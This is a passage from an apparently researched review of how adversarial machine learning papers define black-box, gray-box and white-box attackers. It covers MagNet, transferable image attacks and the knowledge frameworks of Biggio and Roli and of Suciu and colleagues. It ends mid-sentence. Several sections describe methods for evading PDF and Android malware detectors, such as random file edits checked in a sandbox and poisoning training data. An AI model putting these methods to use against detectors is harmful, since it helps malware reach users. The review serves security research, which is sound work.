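The EvadeHC attack computes its own score. It applies a long series of random edits to a malicious file. The detector starts to accept the file at step a, and the file stops working as malware at step b. If a comes before b, the files from step a until just before step b evade the detector and still work as malware, as the file at step 3 does when a = 3 and b = 5. If a comes after b, the score b − a measures how close the series came to evasion. For example, the score is −2 when a = 6 and b = 4.

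EvadeHC tries 20 series at a time, keeps the five with the highest scores, and starts again from a point three quarters of the way to b in each. It uses binary search to find the step where the file stops being malicious and the step where the detector begins to accept it, so it doesn't have to test every file in the series. This works as long as neither change reverses later in the series.

EvadeHC also succeeded on all 500 files against both detectors. For most files, evading PDFrate took at most 494 queries to the detector and fewer than 1,237 sandbox tests. Decision-based attacks on images needed far more queries, but they also had to keep the picture looking the same, while a malicious PDF only has to keep working.

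Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed 2,500 queries per file. EvadeHC evaded the strictest version of PDFrate for 35% of the files and the strictest version of Hidost for 62%, compared with 26% and 50% for the earlier attack, which used the detectors' scores. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC's own score is more informative because it also uses the sandbox's results. The comparison somewhat favors EvadeHC, because they tuned its settings on 100 of the files, while Xu and colleagues had picked the earlier attack's settings arbitrarily. Dang and colleagues also stopped the earlier attack from reusing edits that had worked on other files. Even so, hiding the scores didn't protect these detectors.

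| | MalGAN | Xu and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Exact list of 160 | General kind known | Officially unknown |
| Programs or files used to train a surrogate | The target's own, or others from the same website | None | None |
| Feedback | Label | Score | Label |
| What the attack changes | List of features | PDF file | PDF file |
| How the attacker keeps the malware working | Only adds features | Sandbox | Sandbox |

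Whoever chose the editing tool in Dang and colleagues' attack knew roughly what features the detectors used, even if the search algorithm was given no such information. Dang and colleagues say that their attacker knows nothing about the features and treats the tool as another black box. But the tool uses the same PDF software as the earlier attack and makes the same three kinds of edit to the object tree, where both detectors get their features. If the tool edited a part of the file that the detector ignored, the attacker would make no progress, however many queries they made.

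### Feature knowledge in recent papers

Recent papers still differ on whether an attacker who knows the features counts as black-box. Ling and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the target except its output. Yet they classify MalGAN as a black-box attack, even though they say its attacker knows "the complete feature space".

*DeepTrust* (2025), which presents an Android malware detector, explicitly assumes an attacker who fully knows how the detector extracts features, knows a little about the model, and can make unlimited queries that return confidence scores. The paper calls this attacker "gray-box". MalGAN's "black-box" attacker had similar knowledge and access, but without the confidence scores or the limited knowledge of the model.

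Other definitions of "black-box" do not mention the features. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker does not know the training data, learning algorithm, architecture or weights. The attack edits Windows programs directly, so the attacker may not need to know the features.

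## How "gray-box" entered the papers, with conflicting meanings

Avira and *DeepTrust* used "gray-box" for an attacker who knows which features a malware detector computes. In research on image classifiers, the word appeared in 2017 in papers about defenses and usually described how much the attacker knows about the defense. But the papers differed on whether a gray-box attacker knows the defense exists.

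### MagNet's detector and reformer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, presented a defense that leaves the classifier unchanged and inspects each image before the classifier sees it. It relies on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on ordinary images, so they copy ordinary images accurately and unusual ones less accurately. MagNet uses the copies in two ways:

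1. A detector compares the image x with its copy ae(x) and rejects the image if the difference, ‖x − ae(x)‖, is above a threshold. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of ordinary images.
2. A reformer replaces every image that passes the detectors with a copy, and the classifier labels the copy.

For CIFAR-10, they added detectors that run the classifier on both the image and its copy. If the two sets of probabilities differ too much, the detector rejects the image even when the copy looks accurate.

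In the first section, an attack on the four-pixel classifier changed (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9) and flipped the label from A. Suppose an autoencoder copies the altered image as (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.75). The Euclidean distance between the altered image and the copy is 0.3, so a detector with a threshold of 0.35 accepts the altered image. But the copy has a positive score of 0.5, so the classifier returns A again and the attack fails. The attacker could make a larger change, but that would probably also increase the distance and trigger the detector.

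### An attacker who already has the classifier

Meng and Chen assume that the attacker always knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters. Their three labels describe only what the attacker knows about MagNet:

- A black-box attacker doesn't know the defense's parameters.
- A gray-box attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters, including its structure, its settings and its training set.
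- A white-box attacker knows the defense's parameters too.

Read literally, the first definition includes the gray-box attacker, who also lacks the parameters. The difference is clearer in the experiments, where the black-box attacker computed adversarial examples directly on the target's classifier, as if MagNet didn't exist. Most papers would have called this a white-box attack if the classifier had been undefended.

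MagNet did very well against this attacker. Meng and Chen counted a response as correct if MagNet either rejected the adversarial example or labeled it correctly. By this measure, accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92.0% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Without MagNet, three of the attacks, all versions of Carlini and Wagner's, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%. MagNet lowered accuracy on ordinary images slightly on MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%, and more on CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%.

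When the attacker knew the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example fooled MagNet. Meng and Chen thought that no defense was likely to survive a white-box attack, so they aimed to stop the gray-box attacker instead. They borrowed an idea from secret keys in cryptography, training several autoencoders and having MagNet pick one at random as the reformer.

This only helps if an example that fools one autoencoder fails against the others. To make the autoencoders differ, Meng and Chen trained n of them together to minimize

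L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x))

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and m(x) is the average of the n copies. The first term rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards copies that differ from the average. α, set to 0.2, controls the weight of the second term.

The MagNet paper tested eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was at most 0.1% when MagNet used the same autoencoder the attacker had used to craft the adversarial examples, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used any of the other seven. When MagNet picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was about 81%.

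The choice of autoencoder was in effect a key with only eight possible values, and 81% is almost exactly the result that guessing it would produce. The attacker guesses right one time in eight, and the defense works about 93% of the time otherwise.

The attacker in this test also didn't match the definition. A gray-box attacker isn't supposed to have the defense's parameters, but this one had the parameters of one of the defender's eight autoencoders. It attacked only that autoencoder, though, rather than trying to fool several at once. Because the attack could handle only one network, Meng and Chen also removed the detectors, and they therefore used examples that only just crossed the classifier's boundary. They acknowledged that examples a classifier mislabels with higher confidence often transfer better. The test therefore gave little information about an attacker who trains many autoencoders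 and attacks them together.

### An older idea under a new name

Meng and Chen wrote that they were proposing the gray-box threat model, and the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) credits them with it. They may have been the first to use the word for attacks on defended neural networks, but cryptographers already had a "grey-box" model. Their attacker was not entirely new, since the limited-knowledge attacker of Biggio and colleagues (2013) also knew the type of model but not its trained parameters.

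Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, built on that older scheme. Their paper came out in the same month as *MagNet* and tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the unprotected classifier.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
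- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Carlini and Wagner credit their three types of attacker, with zero, limited and perfect knowledge, to Biggio and colleagues, although the 2013 paper had defined only limited and perfect knowledge. Adding the zero-knowledge attacker is useful because it makes explicit whether the attacker is aware of the defense. In these terms, the black-box attacker in Meng and Chen's experiments has zero knowledge. Their gray-box attacker resembles the limited-knowledge attacker, but has the actual training set.

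One of the ten methods, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples. The table shows how it performed on MNIST. The last column gives the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Attacker | Result | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The defense detected 98.5% of the examples | 2.05 |
| Limited knowledge | 98% of the attacks succeeded | 5.3 |
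| Perfect knowledge | 100% of the attacks succeeded | 2.26 |

To simulate limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half. The attacker trained a defended network on one half and used it to craft examples against a defended network trained on the other. Knowing how the defense worked raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%, even without the target's parameters or training images. The attacker had to change the images more than twice as much as one with perfect knowledge, but most of that was needed to transfer examples between networks, since the same test on undefended networks required an average change of 5.1.

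Another method, by Feinman and colleagues, compares an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training data and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attack still succeeded, with changes no larger than those made by an attacker with perfect knowledge. In these tests, an attacker who knew the method needed little or none of the defender's data.

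Carlini and Wagner name the three attackers clearly, but they also call the limited-knowledge test a "black-box attack". So in May 2017, "black-box" could mean an attacker who ignores the defense, as in Meng and Chen's experiments, or one who trains a copy of it. A month later, Mądry and colleagues used the word for both.

### Two later attacks on MagNet

Six months after *MagNet*, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested an attack closer to Meng and Chen's definition of gray-box. Their attacker had the classifier but none of the defender's autoencoders, so the attacker trained a separate set and crafted examples to get past all of them together. These examples produced the attacker's chosen label on the real defense 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average change to the images was 37% larger on MNIST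 and 50% larger on CIFAR-10 than in attacks on the undefended classifiers.

Random selection had protected MagNet only from an attacker who targeted a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen had explicitly assumed that an attacker couldn't feasibly fool all the possible defenses at once, and Carlini and Wagner showed that this was wrong. They advised researchers who claim gray-box security to test it with examples crafted on a copy of the specific defense. An attacker who doesn't know the exact parameters can still do better than transferring examples from an unprotected network.

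Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could get past MagNet without knowing about it. They crafted examples on the undefended classifier, as Meng and Chen had, but used a newer attack that leaves unimportant pixels unchanged. About 90% of the examples got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for Carlini and Wagner's older attack.

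Part of this difference may come from the size of the changes. The newer attack's successful changes were on average nearly twice as large as the older attack's on MNIST and about six times as large on CIFAR-10, measured by Euclidean distance. Lu and colleagues also attacked a weaker defense than the published one, since they trained MagNet themselves and couldn't reproduce its reported results. On CIFAR-10, their version let through 52% of the older attack's examples, whereas Meng and Chen reported less than 20% at every setting they tried.

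Lu and colleagues call this attack "oblivious" and "black-box", and reserve "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the defense technique but not its exact parameters. This is consistent with *MagNet*. But their introduction also applies "black-box" to attacks in which the attacker knows nothing about the classifier, even though their own attacker had access to the classifier and lacked only the defense.

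### Gray-box without knowledge of the defense

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) gave "gray-box" a nearly opposite meaning. Its gray-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters but "is unaware of the defense strategy". Meng and Chen had called this attacker black-box in their experiments.

The defense transforms each ImageNet picture before a ResNet-50 classifies it. Guo and colleagues tried cropping, rounding pixel values, JPEG compression, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and builds the smoothest picture that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of other, unaltered photographs. The last two methods remove fine detail, including much of what an attacker adds. They also have steps without a usable gradient and can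 include random choices, so Guo and colleagues expected an attacker to have trouble accounting for them.

The undefended network classified 76% of ordinary pictures correctly, but very few of the attacked ones. Under the gray-box attack, accuracy was 40% to 60% with cropping and 30% to 40% with the two newer transformations.

For what they called the black-box test, Guo and colleagues trained new networks on transformed pictures but reused the same adversarial images. The attack became black-box only because the owner had replaced the network whose parameters the attacker knew. With image quilting, the new ResNet-50 classified about 65% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 70% of ordinary ones.

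Guo and colleagues then gave the attacker the new networks but not the transformations, and called this setting "gray-box" as well. Accuracy with quilting fell by at least 25 points, to between 31% and 40% depending on the attack. The drop shows how much of the earlier protection had come from keeping the new networks secret. They also call this setting "white-box" once when discussing the results.

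None of these attackers knew about the transformations, although the paper's introduction says the defenses should work even when the attacker has information about them. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this secrecy gave their defenses an advantage in the comparison with the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues. Against the DeepFool attack, image cropping kept accuracy at 45%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 2%.

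In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first reproduced the accuracy of more than 60% that Guo and colleagues had reported for the strongest versions of their defense, using an Inception v3 network. They then ran an attack that took the defense's transformation into account. It used an approximation for steps with no usable gradient and averaged over many possible outcomes of random steps. With the smallest changes that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack produced the chosen label.

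According to a footnote, the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting is done. This would be a third kind of attacker, who knows that the owner uses quilting but lacks some of the details. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues tested this attacker.

### Gray-box as a halfway-trained network

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), Vivek, Mopuri and Babu used "gray-box" to describe the network used to craft adversarial examples. They saved a copy of a network after each pass through the training data, then crafted adversarial examples on these copies to attack the fully trained network.

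Vivek and colleagues called the attack "extended white-box" if the snapshots came from a network with the same architecture and training procedure as the target, and "extended black-box" if either differed. Both count as gray-box. The first resembles the attack by *MagNet*'s gray-box attacker, who knows how the owner trained the defense but not the final parameters. Vivek and colleagues remark that the second is hardly different from an ordinary black-box attack, except that the surrogate may be only partly trained.

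Vivek and colleagues hardened networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by training them on one-step adversarial examples. The finished networks resisted one-step examples computed from their own parameters much better than examples computed from snapshots saved early in training, a weakness that the usual test had missed. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem, gradient masking, using examples from other networks. Vivek and colleagues then added examples from earlier snapshots to the training data, which removed the sharp drops in accuracy.

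This is a useful test for the target's owner, who can easily save snapshots. An outside attacker would rarely have those snapshots, but one who knows the training procedure could produce similar ones.

### The same attacker under different labels

The table compares the attackers in these papers. "Not stated" means that the definition doesn't mention the training data.

| Paper and label | Classifier's parameters | Defense | Training data |
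|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen, "black-box" | Known | Ignored in the tests | Not stated |
| Meng and Chen, "gray-box" | Known | Known except for its parameters | Known |
| Carlini and Wagner (May 2017), "limited-knowledge" or "black-box" | Known if the detector is a separate model | Known except for its parameters | Similar data only |
| Lu and colleagues, "black-box" | Known | Unknown | Not stated |
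| Guo and colleagues, "gray-box" | Known | Unknown | Not stated |
| Vivek and colleagues, "extended white-box", a kind of gray-box | Only those of earlier snapshots | Known | Known |

Lu and colleagues call an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about the defense "black-box", while Guo and colleagues call the same attacker "gray-box". Meng and Chen use "gray-box" for an attacker who can train a copy of the defense, whom Carlini and Wagner call "black-box". These two kinds of attacker can have very different chances of success. Against the defense by Grosse and colleagues, being able to train a copy took attackers from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. So a reader who learns only that a defense resists gray-box attacks can't tell whether it resists anyone who knows about it.

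"Gray-box" was useful when a defense was separate from the classifier, because an attacker could have all the parameters of one and none of the other, and neither "black-box" nor "white-box" describes that clearly. Meng and Chen admitted that MagNet failed against white-box attacks, but with "gray-box" they could still claim more than security against an attacker who ignores the defense. Their definition of the term made the claim specific enough for Carlini and Wagner to test and refute, but later papers used the term without that definition.

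Athalye and colleagues complained that papers used these labels for slightly different attackers, "often overloading the same word". They listed what an owner might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining the labels. Most of their items are among the seven questions in the first section, but the randomness used when the system classifies an image is not. An attacker may know the actual random choice or only the range of possible choices.

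For Athalye and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows which choices a randomized defense can make and how likely each one is, but not which one it makes. Against MagNet, such an attacker would have the parameters of all eight autoencoders without knowing which one MagNet had picked. Meng and Chen meant their random selection to stop gray-box attackers, but their test was closer to this kind of white-box attack, though the attack used only one of the eight autoencoders.

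### Later definitions

Surveys did not settle the meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* credits the gray-box scenario to Meng and Chen but defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the classifier or the defense, whereas Meng and Chen's black-box attacker knew the classifier completely. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is closer to Guo and colleagues' usage. Its gray-box attacker may know the features, architecture, parameters and training data, but not the defense.

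Other definitions don't involve a defense. In one, the attacker has the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses a broader definition, and its examples include an attacker who has the architecture without the parameters and one who has similar training data. By that definition, many of the transfer attacks called black-box between 2016 and 2018 were gray-box. Biggio and Roli had already called limited-knowledge attacks "gray-box" in December 2017.

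The word has also spread to other kinds of attack and model. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) studies attackers who try to extract private information from a network. Its gray-box attacker has full access to some of the network's layers and none to the others.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) concerns models that combine training data with a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which parameter values are likely. Its gray-box attacker knows neither the target's prior nor its data, and uses a different prior and a different dataset from the same source. This attacker shifted the model's average prediction about as well as a white-box attacker when changes to the input were small, but did much worse when they were larger. No gray-box attack succeeded in altering the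 model's whole range of predictions, however large the change.

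## Three attempts in 2017 and 2018 to say what the attacker knows

Between December 2017 and June 2018, three works tried to describe attackers item by item. The first was *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's survey of attacks on machine learning. The second, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* by Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), proposed a model of the attacker and used it to look for unstated assumptions in earlier papers. The third was a lecture by Goodfellow with a slide titled "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks". The first two built openly on older research on spam and malware, including the F, T and C of Šrndić and Laskov.

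### Four components and a hat

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, a list in a fixed order:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimizes), and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an approximate version. D̂ is a surrogate dataset from a similar source, f̂ is a stand-in algorithm the attacker picked, and ŵ is the parameters the attacker gets by training on D̂. The survey names four combinations.

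| Setting | Tuple |
|---|---|
| Perfect-knowledge white-box | (D, X, f, w) |
| Limited-knowledge gray-box with surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| Limited-knowledge gray-box with surrogate learners | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Zero-knowledge black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

If each component can be exact or approximate, there are 16 possible tuples, and many experiments of the period match none of the four in the table. In the usual transfer test between two ImageNet networks, the attacker has the target's training images but not its architecture, so the tuple is (D, X, f̂, ŵ). Mądry and colleagues' attack from an independently trained copy of the defended network is (D, X, f, ŵ). Biggio and Roli allow for other kinds of gray-box attack, so both attacks would count as gray-box, although the papers reporting them called them "black-box".

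The tuple is more precise than the labels, but the hat doesn't show how good an approximation is. D̂ covers both the 100 PDF files that Biggio and colleagues drew from the target's own collection in 2013 and the pictures that Jalwana and colleagues scraped from the internet. The hat on w also differs from the others, because an attacker has D̂ before the attack starts but has to produce ŵ by training a surrogate.

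### Why "zero knowledge" is not zero

By late 2017, several papers had claimed that an attacker could succeed just by querying the target, without substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. Biggio and Roli thought this claim needed "some clarification" and gave three reasons.

First, the attacker knows what the classifier is for, as any user would.

Second, the attacker must have some idea of which changes to an input will affect the features. The paper's example is a malware detector based on dynamic analysis, which runs a program and monitors what it does. If an attacker adds code that never executes, the program behaves exactly as before, so the detector's verdict can't change and the attacker learns nothing from it. The attacker therefore needs to know, or find out, at least whether the detector examines a program's code or its behavior. Attackers of image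 classifiers already have this knowledge, because everyone knows that the input features are pixels.

Third, the task gives away the kind of training data. A network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

The second reason is the strongest. The PDF editing tool of Dang and colleagues supports it, because the tool already changed the right part of the file. The third reason is weaker, because knowing that a hospital trained its classifier on medical scans doesn't give an attacker any scans, and an attacker who can't get similar data has no D̂ to train on.

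The point about pixels also needs qualifying, because an online service may resize or compress a photograph in ways the attacker doesn't know about.

Biggio and Roli kept the name "zero-knowledge" for this setting even though they had just argued that it was misleading. Their tuple is more accurate, since the hats on all four components indicate that the attacker has approximate knowledge of each.

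Their argument implies that an attack on an image classifier can never be black-box in their sense. The zero-knowledge tuple differs from the last gray-box one only in having X̂ instead of X, and if the attacker always knows that the features are pixels, X̂ becomes X. The attack by Papernot and colleagues on MetaMind therefore has the gray-box tuple (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), even though the survey discusses it under "black-box".

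### The same tuple under another label

Nine months later, Biggio and Roli, with six co-authors, called this tuple black-box in *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied why some attacks transfer between models better than others. It used the same four components and the same hat notation, but only two settings.

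| Tuple | *Wild Patterns*, December 2017 | Demontis and colleagues, September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| (D, X, f, w) | Perfect-knowledge white-box | Perfect-knowledge white-box |
| (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Limited-knowledge gray-box | Limited-knowledge black-box |
| (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Zero-knowledge black-box | Not used |

The attacker in the middle row knows the features exactly, collects data from a similar source, and trains a surrogate of some other type. Demontis and colleagues say they are simplifying, and refer readers to *Wild Patterns* for the definition of gray-box. They add in a footnote that for images they treat the pixels as the features, "consistently with other recent work on black-box attacks". That is fair for images, where the two settings are hard to tell apart anyway, but they also attacked an Android malware detector, and there an attacker who knows the features has a real advantage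 over one who doesn't.

Both papers print the tuple, which shows that only the name for the attacker changed. Without checking the symbols, a reader comparing a "black-box" result in one paper with a "gray-box" result in the other would think the attackers differed.

The definition changed again in August 2019, when the conference slides for *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) defined black-box as "query access to the model". Queries were optional in the 2018 text, where the attacker could "potentially" use the target's answers to relabel the surrogate data. The definition had shifted from what the attacker knows to what the attacker can do with the running model.

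The experiments listed on the slides are transfer attacks, in which Demontis and colleagues paired eight surrogates with twelve targets. They found that simpler models, which fit their training data less closely, made better surrogates for adversarial examples against every target. For attacks that corrupt the training data, the best surrogate was about as complex as the target. An attacker may therefore gain little from copying a complex target's settings to fool the finished model, but has more reason to learn them to corrupt its training.

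### Features, algorithms, instances and leverage

Suciu and colleagues posted their paper in March 2018. They complained that earlier papers gave the attacker inconsistent powers under the same name. The "black-box" attacker of Papernot and colleagues knew the full feature representation, for example, while that of Xu and colleagues had only the raw files. Their own model has four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

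- Features: the set R of features that the attacker knows about, or can "read".
- Algorithms: the learning algorithm A′ that the attacker uses in place of the target's algorithm A. This dimension also covers whether the attacker knows the parameters.
- Instances: the labeled training examples S′ that the attacker has, which may overlap with the target's.
- Leverage: the set W of features that the attacker can change, or "write".

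Suppose a detector computes five features from each program, and the attacker knows about the first four but can change only the first two. Then R = {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄} and W = {x₁, x₂}. W can also contain features that are not in R, because an attacker may change a feature without knowing about it. For instance, when Xu and colleagues inserted pages into a PDF file, they also changed its font count.

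In the slides for their talk, Suciu and colleagues apply the model to Drebin, a detector of Android malware. Drebin's training data is public, so the attacker can have all the instances. An attacker could guess that Drebin's algorithm is a linear support vector machine, but would not know its parameters. Some features come from an app's manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, and an attacker can easily read and edit these features. Others come from the app's disassembled code, and an attacker may not know them or may find them hard to change.

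The slides go too far in stating that existing models of the attacker can't express partial knowledge of the features or partial leverage. Šrndić and Laskov had represented feature knowledge with its own letter in 2014, and had noted that they could manipulate only some of PDFrate's features. *Wild Patterns* puts a hat on X, the feature set, to mark partial knowledge of it, and treats limits on what the attacker can change under a separate heading, "capability". In the paper itself, Suciu and colleagues say more carefully that the 2014 scheme covers features, algorithm and instances only coarsely and omits leverage. The main advantage of their model is that an experimenter can vary the share of the features or instances that the attacker knows and measure the effect.

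### Looking for unstated assumptions

Suciu and colleagues audited earlier attacks by checking, for each dimension, whether the paper specified how limited the attacker was and whether it evaluated the attack under such limits. If a paper needed the attacker to have something but never said so, they marked an implicit assumption. The table states in words their results for five attacks on finished models. They also audited four attacks on training data.

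| Attack | Features | Algorithms | Instances | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, PDF malware | Specified and evaluated | Specified and evaluated | Specified, not evaluated | Specified and evaluated |
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind and others | Implicit | Specified and evaluated | Specified and evaluated | Implicit |
| A 2016 attack that copies models through queries | Specified and evaluated | Specified and evaluated | Specified and evaluated | Implicit |
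| Fast gradient sign method | Implicit | Implicit | Irrelevant | Implicit |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Implicit | Specified and evaluated | Irrelevant | Implicit |

Only Xu and colleagues, whose edits had to leave the malware working, specified what the attacker could change. The papers on image attacks took for granted that the attacker could alter every pixel. The attacks by Papernot and colleagues also required the attacker to know the input format, which the audit correctly identifies as an assumption.

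Some of the other entries are doubtful. A later version of the paper, which explains each entry, says that the work on the fast gradient sign method did not evaluate transfer. But in that work Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested adversarial examples made on one digit network against another. The later version also describes the model as "known to the attacker" in the attack by Xu and colleagues, though that attack needs only the detector's score.

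The two questions are also only about whether a paper discusses the attacker's limits, not whether its experiments stay within them. Papernot and colleagues get full marks for instances, although in their traffic-sign test the attacker's seed images came from the target's own benchmark.

None of the letters in FAIL stands for queries. Suciu and colleagues mention them among the constraints that depend on the particular attack, as part of the attacker's budget, which may limit how many the attacker can send. In the audit, however, they count queries as instances. Papernot and colleagues get their marks in the instances column because they state that the attacker queries the model and report how many queries it takes. This makes some sense, since each answer gives the attacker one more labeled example. But it puts an attacker who stole part of the training set in the same column as one who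 sent 6,400 images to a web service. It also wouldn't work for ZOO or the Boundary Attack, which use the target's answers directly and train no surrogate.

### An earlier attack with knowledge taken away

Suciu and colleagues then tested how much each dimension matters. They used JSMA, an attack from the 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues that proposed the five-level scale. JSMA picks pairs of pixels that most increase the score of the label the attacker wants, or most reduce the scores of the others, and changes them until the network gives that label. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST with 98.95% accuracy. In each of 11 experiments, they limited the attacker along one dimension and ran 100 attacks. The table leaves out the experiment that varied the number of extra training images.

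| What the attacker had | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Surrogate with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate with half as many neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images, plus new ones to make 50,000 | 96% | 19% |
| Knowledge of the middle 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
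| Knowledge of the middle 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Control over 62% of the pixels | 80% | 80% |
| Control over 41% of the pixels | 80% | 34% |
| Control over 18% of the pixels | 80% | 4% |

(The text of the paper gives 62% and 32% as the shares of pixels removed in the two knowledge tests. But cutting a frame of three pixels from a 28 × 28 image leaves 22 × 22, or 62%, and cutting a frame of six leaves about a third, so these must be the shares that remained.)

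An attacker who could test only on the shallower surrogate would have seen 99 of 100 attacks succeed, but only ten would have fooled the target.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding the features hurts the attacker most. They also say that their results for the two altered architectures contradict Papernot and colleagues' finding that architecture has little effect on transfer. They suggest that the way Papernot and colleagues chose their artificial training images made the earlier surrogates closer to the target.

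The table doesn't quite support either conclusion, because it lacks a control. The white-box attacker succeeds equally often on the surrogate and the target, apparently because they are the same network. In the next six rows, the attacker trains a separate surrogate, so it lacks the target's parameters as well as whatever knowledge the row takes away. To separate the two effects, Suciu and colleagues would have needed a surrogate with the target's architecture and all of its training images but different random starting weights, like Mądry and colleagues' independent copy.

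The closest baseline in the table is the surrogate that shared the target's architecture and most of its images, which reached 19%. Compared with that figure, halving the number of neurons did not lower the attacker's result, removing a layer lowered it by nine points, and hiding the outer pixels lowered it by 12 to 16. By this measure, features are still the most important, but by a few points rather than the 73 to 77 that a comparison with the white-box attacker suggests.

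JSMA was also poorly suited to measuring transfer. It aims for one particular wrong label and stops as soon as the surrogate outputs it. Targeted attacks also transferred poorly in the tests of Liu and colleagues, and Demontis and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that examples transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, had accepted any wrong label and made large changes to the whole image. JSMA lost three quarters of its success when the attacker was missing only a fifth of the training images, so its results are weak evidence about attacks that transfer well.

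The leverage tests avoid the first problem because the attacker kept the target's own network. The attacker altered the image as usual, and Suciu and colleagues then undid every change near the border. Controlling 62% of the pixels worked as well as controlling all of them. But the attacker didn't know about the restriction, and the success rates of 34% and 4% would probably have been higher if the attack had stayed within the permitted area from the start.

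### Hidden features in a malware detector

Suciu and colleagues ran similar tests on Drebin with StingRay, their own poisoning attack. A poisoning attack adds examples to the training data so that the model learns to misclassify a particular input, which the attacker leaves unaltered. Here the attacker added harmless apps that shared some features with a malicious app, so that Drebin would pass the malicious one.

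| What the attacker had | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 50% |
| A different training algorithm | 33% |
| The right kind of model, but not its settings | 35% |
| 10% of the training apps | 27% |
| Knowledge of 60% of the features | 12% |
| Knowledge of 20% of the features | 3% |
| Control over only the features in the manifest | 32% |

These results cover a case that Šrndić and Laskov had not tested, an attacker without the features. They support the pair's view that features matter most, at least for poisoning. An attacker who knew more than half of Drebin's 545,333 features did worse than one who had only a tenth of its training data.

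Demontis and colleagues also tested attacks on this detector, Drebin, and their "black-box" attacker knew all of its features. The FAIL results don't carry over directly, because Demontis and colleagues tested adversarial examples on Drebin, not poisoning. But the results suggest that knowing the feature set (X in the tuple), as this attacker does, helps a malware author more than knowing the learning algorithm (f) would.

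### Goodfellow's questions

Goodfellow gave his lecture at a workshop on deep learning and security in 2018 and published it that June, with a commentary on each slide. He treats an attack as a game and says a researcher defining that game must specify what each side can do, what each side wants, and who moves first.

The slide on "gray box" attacks begins with the order of moves. If the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attacks or design preprocessing to remove them, and usually wins. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the defense and adapt, which makes defending extremely difficult. Goodfellow's example of the attacker going first is the text CAPTCHA, a distorted word that only people are meant to be able to read. The attacker here is the CAPTCHA's designer, who has to commit to a design before anyone trains a program to read it. Programs have been able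 to read such words since 2013.

Neither of the other two schemes makes this distinction as plainly, and it explains much of the confusion over "gray-box". Guo and colleagues tested their image transformations on adversarial examples made without those transformations, so the attacker had in effect moved first. The defense failed when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner let the defender move first and designed their attack in response.

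For games in which the defender goes first, the slide calls full knowledge "white box" and limited knowledge "black box". It then lists questions, which in slightly shortened form are:

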